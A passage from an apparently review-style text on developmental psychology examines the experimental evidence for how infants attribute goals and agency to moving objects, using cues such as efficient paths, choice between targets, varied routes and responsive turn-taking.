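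Liu and Spelke's result also complicates the idea that efficiency is a cue. The babies had only seen the agent waste effort, yet they expected it to move efficiently once there was a barrier. Liu and Spelke concluded that babies already expect agents in general to minimise effort. On this view, babies don't need to see efficient movement before they expect it, but something else must lead them to treat the object as an agent. However, babies who saw the same wasteful jumps and then a test without a barrier looked equally at the high jump and a lower one. Wik suggests that wasteful behaviour makes babies less likely to attribute a goal but doesn't rule it out, which fits both results.

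### Efficiency without signs of life

The balls in the 1995 animation swelled, hesitated and set off unaided, so the babies had other reasons to treat them as agents. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) first found that nine-month-olds passed the barrier test but six-month-olds did not. They then removed the signs of self-propulsion by using the circle that flew in from outside the screen, and nine- and twelve-month-olds still expected the efficient route. A third experiment showed that the babies had not transferred an agent's properties from one object to the other.

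The six-month-olds probably failed more because of the display than because of their age. Babies of about that age passed in Liu and Spelke's experiment, and in another where a box varied its route.

Biro and colleagues use the 1999 results to argue against theories in which a baby must recognise something as a person or an agent before interpreting its movements as aimed at a goal. They propose that babies start by considering a possible goal for any movement and keep it if the movement would be an efficient way to reach that goal. In their account, babies also learn over time that goals tend to go together with faces, hands and self-propulsion. The experiment supports this order only indirectly, because even nine-month-olds have had plenty of time to learn such associations.

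Efficiency also matters when the agent is obviously a person. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes an experiment by Woodward and Sommerville with two transparent boxes, each with a toy inside. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one box, open it and take the toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys, and the babies looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. For another group, the toys stood in front of the boxes, so opening a box didn't help the hand get a toy. These babies had no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch. The rule about straight lines can't explain this result, because the babies' expectations depended on whether opening the box helped the hand get the toy.

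Babies also consider efficiency when they imitate people. Most 14-month-olds who had seen a woman switch on a light with her forehead later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only a minority did. One interpretation is that these babies understood that she had used her head because her hands were occupied, and used their own hands because it was easier.

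### Inferring a hidden wall or an unseen goal

Csibra and Gergely call this way of interpreting movement the teleological stance, from the Greek word for an end. It relates an action, an end and the constraints of the situation, such as walls. The three fit together if the action is the most efficient one available for reaching the end under those constraints. Someone who knows two of them can therefore often work out the third:

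| What the baby knows | What the baby infers | Test | Age at which babies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End and constraints | Action | The wall disappears | 9 and 12 months |
| Action and constraints | End | A chase goes off the screen | 12 months, not 9 |
| Action and end | Constraints | Something hides the space under a jump | 12 months, not 9 |

Csibra and colleagues reported the last two tests in 2003. In the chase, a small ball passes through a narrow gap between two barriers and leaves the screen. A larger ball follows it, going round the barriers and continuing in the same direction. The babies never see it catch the small ball. The experimenters then widened the gap for one group, who looked longer when the large ball made its old detour than when it went through. For another group, they revealed the hidden part of the scene, where the small ball had stopped. These babies looked longer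 when the large ball went past the small one and left than when it stopped beside it. The twelve-month-olds had apparently inferred that the large ball was trying to catch the small one.

To test whether babies could infer an obstacle, the experimenters showed twelve-month-olds a ball jumping towards another ball while a screen hid the space beneath the jump. When the experimenters removed the screen, the babies looked longer if the space was empty than if it contained an obstacle. They had never seen an obstacle there, which is further evidence against the explanation that babies merely notice a missing object. The empty space was physically possible, and was strange only if the ball had been taking the most efficient route.

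By about ten months, babies also seem to recognise a goal that an agent fails to achieve. In an experiment by Brandone and Wellman that Wik describes, a person reached over a barrier for a ball. Ten- and twelve-month-olds expected a direct reach once the barrier was gone, even if the person had never got the ball. Eight-month-olds expected this only if the earlier reaches had succeeded.

### Goals without mental states

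*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely and colleagues, 1995) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Critics objected that a baby could expect the ball to take a particular path without attributing thoughts to it, and Gergely and Csibra accepted the objection within two years.

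In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) illustrate the difference between teleological and mentalistic explanations with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to a future state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a present state of the chicken. To use the first explanation, a baby needs to represent only the road, the far side and the crossing. To use the second, the baby must also represent the chicken as representing something.

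The two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions only when the agent is wrong about its situation. Suppose a farmer walks the long way round a field because he doesn't know that someone took down the fence yesterday. His route would be efficient only if the fence were still there, as he believes. In the barrier experiments, nothing suggested that the ball was mistaken about the wall, so the results can't show whether babies attributed beliefs to it.

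Csibra and Gergely proposed that babies start with the teleological stance and later extend it to minds by turning ends into desires and constraints into beliefs. They predicted that children with autism, who often have difficulty attributing mental states, would still understand goals. Csibra cites studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as other people did. But the two abilities may develop closer together than Csibra and Gergely first thought. In a later chapter, they accept evidence that even seven-month-olds keep track of what others believe, though they leave open whether babies that young use this to judge efficiency.

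*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports a multi-laboratory study of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In pilot studies, both groups looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it. In the main study, adults looked ahead differently depending on whether the agent knew something or not, but toddlers did not. This fits the view that children understand goals before they understand knowledge, although the toddlers' result is null and the study didn't test efficiency.

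### Whether babies learn efficiency from their own reaching

A rival theory is that babies learn about goals through their own actions. A baby who grabs at a cup finds out that she can get it by reaching, that a straight reach is easiest and that she has to go round whatever is in the way. She then applies this to other people. Much of the evidence is correlational. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical appraisal of the research, cites a finding that six-month-olds who are good at reaching are better at predicting the goals of other people's reaches. But both skills might simply improve as babies mature.

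Sticky mittens allow a better test. Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, but they can if they wear Velcro mittens and the toys have Velcro on them. Sommerville and colleagues (2005) found that three-month-olds passed Woodward's target-switch test after a few minutes of practice with the mittens, while untrained babies failed. In later work, watching someone else use the mittens didn't help.

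Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, combined this training with the barrier test in five experiments on 112 three-month-olds. The trained babies spent three minutes with a sticky ball and a sticky bear. A second group had mittens without Velcro, and a third had no training. All three groups then watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball until the babies got bored. The barrier was then removed, and the person reached either directly or in the same arc as before.

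The trained babies looked longer at the arc (p = 0.015), while the other groups showed no reliable preference. The experimenters then trained 52 more babies. Half saw a barrier that blocked the reach, and these babies again looked longer at the arc (p = 0.002). The other half saw the barrier on the far side of the ball, where it didn't block the reach, and showed no preference.

The trained babies expected people to reach round obstacles only when they have to, but they could not have learned this from the training, because there had been no barriers on the table. Skerry and colleagues concluded that the babies already expected efficiency, and that the training helped them recognise what the person was reaching for. It might have taught them, for example, that a hand can move an object by touching it. This would explain why only trained babies passed, a result that otherwise seems to support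 the rival theory.

If so, untrained babies should pass when the purpose of a reach is clearer. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested this with 152 untrained three-month-olds. In some of their videos, the person picked up the ball. In others she touched it with her fingertips and it lit up and made a soft sound. In a third version her hand stopped 2 cm short of the ball, which lit up half a second later. Looking times after the barrier had gone are in seconds:

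| What happened in the video | Arc | Direct reach | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gloved hand picked up the ball | 18.0 | 16.8 | 0.359 |
| A bare hand picked up the ball | 9.7 | 8.0 | 0.043 |
| The ball lit up at a touch | 15.4 | 12.4 | < 0.001 |
| The same, but the barrier had never been in the way | 8.8 | 10.1 | 0.032 |
| The ball lit up after a gap | 15.3 | 16.4 | 0.649 |
| Replication: lit up at a touch | 12.2 | 7.8 | < 0.001 |
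| Replication: lit up after a gap | 11.4 | 12.9 | 0.567 |

Untrained babies reliably looked longer at the inefficient reach when it caused an immediate, visible change. The replication is especially convincing because Liu and colleagues preregistered its design and analysis, and the researchers did not know which version each baby was watching. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the pattern, since three-month-olds see people pick things up every day but have probably seen few balls that light up when touched.

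Babies can therefore expect others to reach efficiently before they can reach for things themselves. But these babies had watched people for three months, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether babies learn this expectation by watching or begin to develop it before birth. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out the vanishing-obstacle explanation. That explanation would have to apply only to reaches that cause something, because the same barrier vanished when there was a gap, yet the babies did not look longer at the arc.

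In *Knowing before doing*, the largest analysis of this age group, Liu and Almeida (2022) pooled the individual looking times of 650 babies from 30 conditions in eight papers. The strongest influences they found were whether an action had a visible effect on contact and whether the evidence for its goal was unambiguous. The second finding agrees with Woo and colleagues' experiments on whether a reach is for a toy or a place.

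The figure of 650 overstates the amount of new evidence about efficiency. According to the list of conditions in Liu and Almeida's *Supplemental Materials for the manuscript Knowing before doing*, only 264 of the babies took the barrier test, and all of them come from the two studies above. The other 386 took versions of the target-switch test. In the efficiency data, one analysis in the supplement estimates an effect of 2.2 for actions that cause something on contact and 1.8 for mittens training, on the same scale. The 90% intervals, 0.9 to 3.5 and 0.3 to 3.3, overlap so much that neither influence is clearly stronger. When Liu and Almeida accounted more fully for similarities between conditions from the same paper, both intervals included zero, although the simpler analysis fitted the data better.

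Training therefore seems to help, but perhaps not by improving babies' motor skills. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, found that two weeks of daily practice did not improve reaching in 96 Swedish three-month-olds. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues review found that trained babies attributed goals only to someone who wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, which would be surprising if they had just acquired a general concept of a goal. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) also suggest that the benefit may come from the conceptual, statistical or causal information babies pick up during training rather than from the motor experience.

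There is some evidence that monkeys also judge actions by their efficiency. In a later chapter, Csibra and Gergely cite a 2008 study of macaques by Rochat and colleagues as support for the view that other primates do this too. Experience seems to matter for monkeys as well, since the study's subtitle is "goal familiarity shapes monkeys' action understanding". Csibra and Gergely suspect that monkeys look for a goal mainly when there is some sign of a valuable one, such as food, whereas human babies look for goals in almost everything. They call the babies' tendency a "teleological obsession" and suggest that it helps them learn what unfamiliar tools and actions are for.

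### The size of the effect

Most of these experiments had around 20 babies per condition, so it helps to look at them together. Wik's meta-analysis covers 15 papers published between 1995 and 2019, with 1,020 babies aged 3 to 15 months. In 36 conditions with 737 babies, the agent at first moved efficiently. In 17 control conditions with 283 babies, it did not. Wik measured how much longer the babies looked at the inefficient test event as a standardised difference, *d*, where zero means no preference:

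- After efficient movement: *d* = 0.43 (p < 0.001)
- After inefficient movement: *d* = −0.07 (p = 0.32)

The difference between the two was significant. The near-zero result for the controls also addresses the concern that the control group in the 1995 experiment might have been too small to reveal a preference.

The effect varied a lot between studies and did not rise steadily with age. It was 0.19 at about three and a half months (not significant), 0.57 at six to seven months, 0.32 at eight to ten months and 0.83 at twelve to fourteen months. Wik sees some support for a developmental milestone towards the end of the first year, but notes that two unusually large results may have inflated the figure for the oldest group.

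There are also signs of publication bias. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a pattern that was significant in two statistical tests, and the largest effect came from a study of 14 babies. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.43. Wik still considers 0.43 a good estimate because the analysis included a wide range of experiments, even some whose designers had expected weak results, but that range doesn't make up for missing unpublished experiments.

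Even if the true effect were 0.43, an experiment with 20 babies would produce a significant result only about half the time. A single null result, like the one from six-month-olds in 1999, is therefore weak evidence that babies of that age don't expect efficiency.

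## Choosing between targets and varying the path

A moving object can show flexibility in two ways that are easy to confuse: choice, which is going to only one of two available targets, and path variation, which is reaching the same target by different paths.

Choosing between targets rules out the explanation that something had only one place to go, while varying the path rules out a fixed route. A bee that lands on the only flower in a garden may have had nowhere else to go, but that can't explain why a bee passes a daisy to reach a foxglove. A tram arrives at the station every morning because its rails lead there, but a taxi that takes a different street each day can't be on rails. Neither cue rules out both explanations. The tram also passes the museum every day without stopping, so it appears to choose the station even though it is on rails, and the taxi may be going to the only place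 in town that is open.

A mover can reach the same end by different paths when circumstances differ, as when the circle in the 1999 experiment flew higher over a taller column. This is called equifinality. A path can also vary when circumstances stay the same, if two routes are equally good and the mover sometimes takes one and sometimes the other.

### A box with two targets

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, gave five-month-olds the target-switch test with a self-propelled box instead of a hand. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe the procedure in *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*. The box first moved back and forth in the middle of the apparatus. Then two objects appeared, and the box went to one and rested against it. After the objects swapped places, the babies looked longer when the box went to the other object. At the time, no study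 had found that babies under five months attributed goals even to people.

Other babies saw the box approach an object that stood alone, and the second object appeared only in the test. These babies looked for about the same time whichever object the box approached. The box moved by itself in both versions, so self-propulsion was not enough to make babies expect it to keep approaching the same object.

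The babies also had no expectation when the box had a long handle that stuck out through the side wall.

### Goal or preference

Luo and Baillargeon suggested that the babies in the one-target condition may have thought the box was trying to reach the object, but couldn't tell which object it would prefer once there were two. Similarly, a child who takes the only biscuit on a plate wants a biscuit, but might have taken cake if there had been any. On this view, a choice shows which object the mover prefers and has no bearing on whether it has a goal, so the one-target result would not be evidence that self-propulsion is insufficient for goal attribution.

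Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, objected that this would make goal attribution almost useless, because new things turn up all the time. A baby who saw one person chasing another would have to stop making predictions as soon as the two entered a crowd.

Hernik and Southgate also tested why babies fail, by adding efficiency as another cue to the mover's goal. The extra cue should help if babies fail because they never attributed a goal, but not if they fail only because they don't know what the mover prefers, since they would still know nothing about the mover's attitude to the new object.

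Three groups of 16 nine-month-olds watched a red block enter at the top of a screen and curve round to a single object near the bottom. The curve was medium, wide, narrow and then medium again. All three groups saw the same paths, but only one group saw a wall that made each detour necessary. Another group saw no wall, and the third saw a wall too short to require such a detour. The object then moved to the other side of the screen, a new object took its place, and the block went to one or the other. Looking times are in seconds:

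| Wall | Block goes to new object | Block goes to old object | Babies who looked longer at the new object event | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the detour necessary | 10.76 | 7.38 | 12 of 16 | 0.029 |
| None | 5.10 | 5.99 | 7 of 16 | 0.28 |
| Too short | 7.55 | 9.72 | 8 of 16 | 0.49 |

The babies in the first group had never seen the block choose between two objects, but they still expected it to stay with the old one. The short wall also rules out the possibility that babies saw the wall as a second object the block had rejected. Hernik and Southgate concluded that babies in earlier one-target experiments had not attributed a goal. If so, self-propulsion is not enough for babies to attribute a goal, and choice is a cue to goals as well as to preferences.

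The groups were small, and the differences between them only just reached significance. A defender of the preference explanation could also reply that the mover's effort to reach an object shows how much it likes the object. But that would mean giving up the original claim that babies must see a choice to infer a preference.

In their 2016 review, Baillargeon and colleagues still attribute the one-target results to the lack of information about preferences. They count the block as an agent because it adjusted to the size of the wall. They also note that babies who have seen an agent choose A over B still expect it to choose A when a new object, C, replaces B. In another experiment they cite, babies expected an agent to go for its preferred object even when the other one took fewer steps to get. An agent's preference can therefore outweigh efficiency in babies' expectations, at least when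 the extra effort is small.

### Going round either side

The barrier test has only one target, so babies can't use a choice between targets as a cue. In Kamewari's study, six-and-a-half-month-olds attributed a goal to a person and a robot but not to a self-moving box, which suggested that babies this young attribute goals only to humans and things that resemble them.

Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, suspected instead that the problem was the box taking the same route round the obstacle on every trial. He repeated the experiment with a box that sometimes passed the obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Both routes were efficient, and nothing else in the scene required the box to switch between them. Babies of the same age now attributed a goal to the box, looking longer when it kept making its detour after the obstacle had gone.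 Csibra concluded that variability is "the single most important behavioural cue" for identifying a goal-directed agent.

Such a small change might matter for at least two reasons. Baillargeon and colleagues think babies look for internal control, meaning signs that a thing chooses when and how to act. A ceiling fan moves by itself, but it does the same thing for as long as it is on. A box that sometimes goes round one side and sometimes the other seems to choose its path.

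Variation could also help babies work out which part of a movement is the goal. If a box always passes on the left and stops beside a ball, its goal could be the ball, the ball's location or the path round the left side. If the path and location change but the box still stops beside the ball, the ball becomes the best candidate. Three-month-olds used what stayed constant in the same way when Woo and colleagues showed them a person reaching.

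### Whether variability matters most

Hernik and Southgate's control groups are a problem for a simple version of Csibra's claim. These groups saw the block take paths of three different widths to the same object, but formed no expectation because the detours were unnecessary. Biro and colleagues make a similar point about the 1999 experiment, where the control group also saw the circle vary its height for no good reason. Variation therefore seems to help only when each path is a sensible way of reaching the goal. Csibra includes this condition in describing his own experiment, where the box varied "within the range of the available efficient actions".

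Path variation is not necessary either. The person and robot in Kamewari's study followed fixed routes, though their human appearance may have made up for the lack of variation. The box in Luo and Baillargeon's study had no human features, and babies attributed a goal to it after it repeatedly approached the same object in the same place. However, the box did change its behavior when the objects appeared.

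That change may explain why choice worked for the box, because choice alone is not sufficient. Baillargeon and colleagues describe experiments in which an oval covered in green fibre approached one of two objects, and twelve-month-olds showed no sign of expecting it to prefer that object later. The result was different if the oval first turned towards the object, as if picking it. Baillargeon and colleagues treat this turn as enough, but Biro and colleagues report that in one of these studies the oval also had to respond to a person.

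Csibra's experiment is good evidence that six-month-olds don't need a human-like agent, and that varying an efficient route helps them. It doesn't show that variability matters more than every other cue. Ranking the cues would require comparing them in the same display, with babies of the same age. Hernik and Southgate describe which cues work best as an open question.

### The mechanical claw

The mechanical claw is a harder case because it reaches for a toy and grasps it, much as a hand does. But in Woodward's test, six- and nine-month-olds don't look longer when the claw switches to the other toy. Some groups of infants that watched inanimate objects even looked longer when the object went to the old toy in its new place.

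The claw's lack of skin and fingers may be only part of the reason. Its movement also never varies, and because it enters from offstage, someone could be working it, as with the box with the handle.

Biro and Leslie (2007) added cues to a wooden rod, which babies otherwise treat much as they treat a claw, and showed it to babies between six and twelve months old. The older babies attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and had an obvious effect on the toy. The youngest did so only if the rod also varied the way it approached the toy.

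Infants respond similarly to unfamiliar hand movements. Six-month-olds don't attribute a goal to a hand that drops onto a toy back first, unless it then moves the toy somewhere else. Infants also attribute a goal to a hand that pokes a toy if its approach varies. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király et al., 2003) argues that earlier experiments failed to find goal attribution because they lacked cues like these. Hands provide weaker evidence than rods, though, because babies may already associate hands with purposeful movement.

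Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, changed babies' reaction to a claw without varying its reach. Forty babies aged six months watched a horse puppet struggle to open a clear box with a toy inside. On the horse's fifth attempt, half the babies saw a claw help it lift the lid, and the other half saw the claw slam the lid shut. The babies saw this twice and then took Woodward's test with the same claw.

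Babies who had seen the claw shut the box looked for 4.95 seconds when it later switched toys and 3.99 seconds when it went to the old toy in a new place (p < 0.05). Sixteen of the 20 looked longer at the switch. Babies who had seen the helpful claw looked for 3.91 seconds at the switch and 4.33 seconds at the old toy in a new place, and only nine of 20 looked longer at the switch. Both groups saw the claw choose between the toys in the same way, so the choice can't explain the difference.

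Forty more babies saw the same opening and closing, but with a third claw in place of the horse. Neither group then expected anything in particular from the claw. Hamlin and Baron concluded that babies, like adults, more readily attribute bad outcomes to an agent than good ones. They doubt that babies learn this from experience, since most of what adults do to babies is helpful.

The statistical evidence is not strong. Hamlin and Baron began with 16 babies per group, found one significant result and a borderline difference between the groups, and then added four babies to each group. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely. The difference between the closing claw that thwarted a horse and the one that thwarted a claw was also borderline (p = 0.057).

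Even if the effect is real, the cue may be working against another's goal rather than harm. The helpful claw lifted the lid together with the horse, so babies could have seen its movement as part of what the horse was doing. The other claw worked against the horse, which may have made it look more as if it had its own goal. The condition with the third claw doesn't settle this, because if babies saw no goal in that claw's struggle with the lid, there was no goal to work against.

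Kano and Call's chimpanzees likewise expected a hand, but not a claw, to stay with its old target. Yet chimpanzees don't seem to need a hand to attribute a goal. Torabian and Grossman cite work by Uller in which infant chimpanzees watched a geometric shape cross a barrier, and take the results as evidence that chimpanzees attribute goals to objects and expect them to act efficiently. As with babies, Kano and Call's chimpanzees may not have attributed a goal to the claw because it was unfamiliar or because it gave no other sign of having one. Testing a claw that varied its approach would help to separate these explanations.

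### Variable behaviour in newly hatched chicks

An experiment on chicks raises the possibility that variability attracts animals with no visual experience. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, put each chick in a corridor with a screen at each end. On both screens, a red rectangle with a white mark at one end moved along a U-shaped path. One rectangle kept the same end in front, as most animals do, while the other switched to leading with its other end halfway along the path.

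Among the first 200 chicks, the females preferred the rectangle that kept swapping ends, spending 36.6% of their choice time near the steady one (p = 0.004), while the males had no preference. The researchers had expected chicks to prefer the steady rectangle. When another 100 chicks saw the rectangles upside down, the females again leaned towards the one that swapped ends, spending 40% of their time near the steady one. Across all conditions, the effect was small for females (*d* = 0.28) and absent for males.

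Rosa-Salva and colleagues suggest that the females may have liked the more variable behaviour, but they proposed this after seeing the results. It also conflicts with one of their earlier experiments, in which chicks preferred a shape that always kept its long axis in line with its path to a more variable one that did so only half the time. To reconcile the two, they would have to assume that variability matters only when the shapes are equally well aligned. The chicks may instead have recognised both rectangles as animal-like and gone to inspect the one that was behaving oddly.

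The chicks' rectangle changed which way it faced on a path that led to no target, whereas the box in Csibra's experiment with babies took different routes to the same place. The females' preference is therefore weak evidence that variability makes a shape more attractive to chicks, and no evidence that it leads them to attribute a goal to the shape.

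## Responding to others

Self-propulsion, efficiency, choice and varied paths can all appear in something that moves alone. Contingency takes at least two things, because it means that what one of them does depends statistically on what the other has just done. For a response that either happens or doesn't, its strength is a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(B acts | A has just acted) − P(B acts | A has not just acted)

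If a dog barks after 90% of knocks on the door, and in 10% of similar moments without a knock, the contingency is 0.8.

As a cue to agency, contingency has to work at a distance. A billiard ball moves when another ball hits it, but contact is enough to explain that. Something that reacts to an event that never touched it may have perceived the event. However, a doorbell also reacts to a button several metres away, because the two are wired together, and two street lamps may come on one after the other every evening because both respond to the fading daylight. An observer who relied on contingency alone would therefore mistake some objects for agents, and much of the research is about what else babies need before they treat something as an agent.

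### Toys that respond to babies

In an experiment published in 1972, John Watson gave two-month-olds a mobile that hung above the crib and moved when they moved their heads. The babies started moving their heads more, and smiled and cooed at the mobile. Babies whose mobile moved regardless of what they did showed no such reaction. This account comes from *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021), which interprets the smiling as a sign that babies treat responsive things as agents.

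But a baby might also smile because it enjoys making something happen. A case report, *Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy*, describes an eight-month-old girl whose development was at the level of a six-week-old. She learned to turn an overhead mobile by kicking a pressure-sensitive pillow, and at about the same time she began smiling, for the first time, at both the mobile and her mother. From one case, we can't tell whether she came to see both as things that respond or became a more cheerful baby.

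Gaze following is harder to explain by pleasure. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) built a dog-sized object covered in brown fake fur, with a light and a beeper hidden inside. It faced a twelve-month-old for one minute. In one condition, it beeped when the baby made a sound and flashed when the baby moved. In another, it replayed the beeps and flashes that a different baby had set off, so it was just as active but did not respond to the baby in front of it. Some babies saw a version with eyes, a nose and ears, and others saw one without a face.

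Johnson and colleagues checked that the two conditions differed. They counted a reaction as contingent if it came within a second of something the baby did. By that definition, the responsive object reacted to 90% of the babies' behaviours, and the unresponsive object's activity coincided with 14% by chance.

The object then beeped and turned 45 degrees to one side. The experimenters counted how often the baby looked to that side and subtracted looks to the other. The average score was 1.35 for a responsive object without a face, 1.18 for an unresponsive object with a face, and 1.54 for a responsive object with a face. All three were reliably above zero and close to the 1.62 for a real person. When the object had no face and didn't respond, the score was −0.46, which was not reliably different from zero. This object had the same fur and made the same turn, so the turn alone can't have directed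 the babies' attention.

The result is good evidence that responsiveness can replace a face as a cue. But the effect may not have come only from the object's responses to the baby. Before the baby's minute with the object, an assistant greeted it, said "How are you?" and waved goodbye. The responsive object turned to her, beeped and flashed in reply, while the unresponsive one stayed still and silent. Babies in the responsive conditions had therefore watched the object hold a sort of conversation with an adult.

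### Watching someone else get a response

Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, tested whether such a conversation works on its own, and whether contingency is the reason. Babies of 12 and 13 months watched an experimenter interact for a minute with a furry, faceless object, which never responded to the babies themselves. The object always produced the same series of beeps and flashes. When the experimenter acted, it waited for him to finish each time before it beeped. Only his behaviour changed between conditions. The object then turned to one side or the other, four times in all, and the scores are the extra seconds that babies spent looking in the direction of the turns:

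| What the experimenter did | Extra looking (seconds) | Reliably above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to the object and smiled | 2.56 | Yes |
| Clapped his hands at it and smiled | 2.05 | Yes |
| Looked at the floor in silence | −0.20 | No |
| Talked and smiled (new babies) | 2.10 | Yes |
| Looked at the floor in silence (new babies) | −0.40 | No |
| Clapped two sticks, looking at his hands | 0.07 | No |
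| Clapped two sticks, looking at the object | −0.49 | No |

Each condition had 25 babies. The object responded just as contingently to the sticks as to the talking, so contingency between an object and a person was not enough for babies to treat the object as an agent. The result for hand clapping is the least reliable, because it disappeared when Beier and Carey counted looks or scored only the first look after each turn.

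Adults responded in much the same way to a bright green object without fur. When asked why it had turned, 11 of 19 used words like "looking" or "wanting" if it had conversed with the experimenter, but only two of 17 did so if it had responded to clapping sticks. In another condition, a bundle of foam tubes wrapped in Christmas lights replaced the experimenter and flashed in the rhythm of the stick claps. Again, only two of 17 adults described the green object in psychological terms.

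Friendly treatment by a person wasn't enough either. When the experimenter chatted to an object that never responded, six of 20 adults described it in psychological terms, reliably fewer than when it responded. Beier and Carey also cite a study in which 13-month-olds did not treat an object as an agent if it had not responded to someone who spoke to it. Contingency contributes, but in these displays it did so only within a recognisable social exchange.

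Babies seem to require less when they take part in the interaction themselves. In other experiments that Beier and Carey review, eight-month-olds followed the turn of an animated object that had moved in response to where they looked, and twelve-month-olds did so for one that had responded to their kicks, even though kicking is not much like conversation. Beier and Carey conclude that babies use different mechanisms for contingencies they take part in and those they only watch. But taking part may simply provide better evidence, because a baby can kick again and see what happens.

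### Shapes that exchange tones

A series of experiments by Tibor Tauzin and György Gergely suggests that babies don't always need a familiar social exchange to see something as an agent. Babies sometimes seemed to see two blobs beeping at each other as agents, depending on which beeps the blobs exchanged.

Tauzin and Gergely started from information theory, which measures how much information a signal carries. A reply that the receiver can predict completely carries none, so they reasoned that babies might look for some variation between the signals in an exchange. Their 2019 paper, *Variability of signal sequences in turn-taking exchanges induces agency attribution*, reported that babies followed a shape's turn if it had exchanged varying signals with another shape, but not if the exchanged signals were identical or if the shape had produced varying signals on its own.

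The 2021 paper added exchanges with no overlap at all between the signals. The procedure was the same for all the babies, who were about ten and a half months old:

1. A blue and a yellow drop-shaped figure face each other from opposite corners of a screen. Neither moves.
2. They take turns to produce three sounds, either musical tones or Morse code, and each glows as it does so. The pause between turns is always one and a half seconds. The babies watch three of these videos, each 24 seconds long.
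3. One figure then appears alone between a green sphere and a red cube. It beeps and turns 45 degrees towards one of them. This happens six times, always with the same object as the target.
4. An eye tracker records where the baby looks in the last second of each video.

The conditions differed only in the sounds. In the identical condition, every turn in a video was the same, so A–B–C always followed A–B–C. In the variable condition, the first sound stayed the same from turn to turn, the second stayed the same half the time and the third always changed. The reply to A–B–C might be A–B–E or A–D–E, so about half the sounds matched. In the random condition, no sounds repeated from one turn to the next, so D–E–F might follow A–B–C.

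With 48 babies per condition, only those who had heard the variable exchange looked reliably more at the object the figure turned towards than at the other. Their preference differed from that of the identical group (p = 0.003) and the random group (p = 0.01), which did not differ from each other. Musical tones and Morse code gave similar results, so the babies were probably not responding to a particular kind of sound. The figures had stayed still throughout the exchange, and the later turn was the same in every condition.

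These results are not fully independent, because Tauzin and Gergely reused the identical and variable groups from the 2019 study and tested only the random group afterwards. The random exchange also contained many more distinct sounds than the others, so the babies may not have been able to take it in.

The experiments seem to conflict with the adults' reaction to the foam tubes, which also involved turn-taking between two unfamiliar objects. The results may be compatible because the tubes and the green object shared only their timing. The beeps repeated nothing from the flashes, much as nothing carried over in the random condition. When signals have no visible connection, observers may need a smiling person to tell them that they are seeing an exchange. The studies also differ in age and method, so this explanation needs its own test.

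### What babies think the tones are for

When babies follow a figure's turn, it suggests that they think the figure can see, but not that they attribute a goal to it. Tauzin and Gergely (2018), in *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, came closer to testing whether babies attribute a goal. Thirteen-month-olds watched a figure put a ball in one of two boxes and leave. The ball then jumped into the other box while a second figure was present. The first figure came back, exchanged tones with the second, and went to one of the boxes.

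After a variable exchange, babies looked longer when the figure went to the empty box (16.89 seconds) than when it went to the ball (10.88 seconds, p = 0.011). They apparently expected the figure to know where the ball was, although it had not seen the ball move and the tones had no established meaning. After an identical exchange, looking times did not differ reliably (12.34 seconds for the empty box and 16.83 seconds for the ball).

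In a second experiment, the ball jumped out of its box and back in again, so the returning figure didn't need to be told where it was. After a variable exchange, the babies should still have expected the figure to go to the ball, but they looked about equally long whichever box it chose. Tauzin and Gergely suggest that an exchange with no apparent purpose made the babies doubt that the figure still wanted the ball. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, then tested it by removing the exchange and keeping everything else the same. Babies again looked longer when the figure went to the empty box.

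Babies also seem to expect signals to affect only certain things, which bears on the difference between contingency and contact. In Tauzin, Körtvélyesi and colleagues (2025), *Infants’ Expectations About the Kinds of Distal Effects Communicative Actions Can Induce*, 13-month-olds saw one figure that exchanged varying tones with a partner, and another that made the same click three times and got no reply. In the test, one figure chased six small balls into a corner, where a screen hid them. The figure then made its sound, and the screen dropped to reveal the balls in two neat rows. Babies looked longer if the figure had clicked (14.43 seconds) than if it had produced varying tones (10.61 seconds, p = 0.035).

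For another 20 babies, the experimenters replaced the balls with blocks that the figure had to push into the corner. These babies looked longer when the blocks lined up after the tones (12.61 seconds) than after the clicks (9.5 seconds, p < 0.001). When the blocks stayed where they were, the type of sound made no reliable difference. Tauzin and colleagues conclude that babies expect agents, but not inert objects, to respond to tones.

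The reversal between balls and blocks is striking, but blocks that arrange themselves after a click should seem just as strange to babies as blocks that do so after a tone. The researchers explain this by saying that babies don't form expectations about sounds that aren't communicative, which would also explain other patterns of looking. The two figures also differed in shape, colour and type of sound, and only one got replies, so the experiment can't show which of these differences made the babies treat that figure's sounds as communication.

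### Dependence without full predictability

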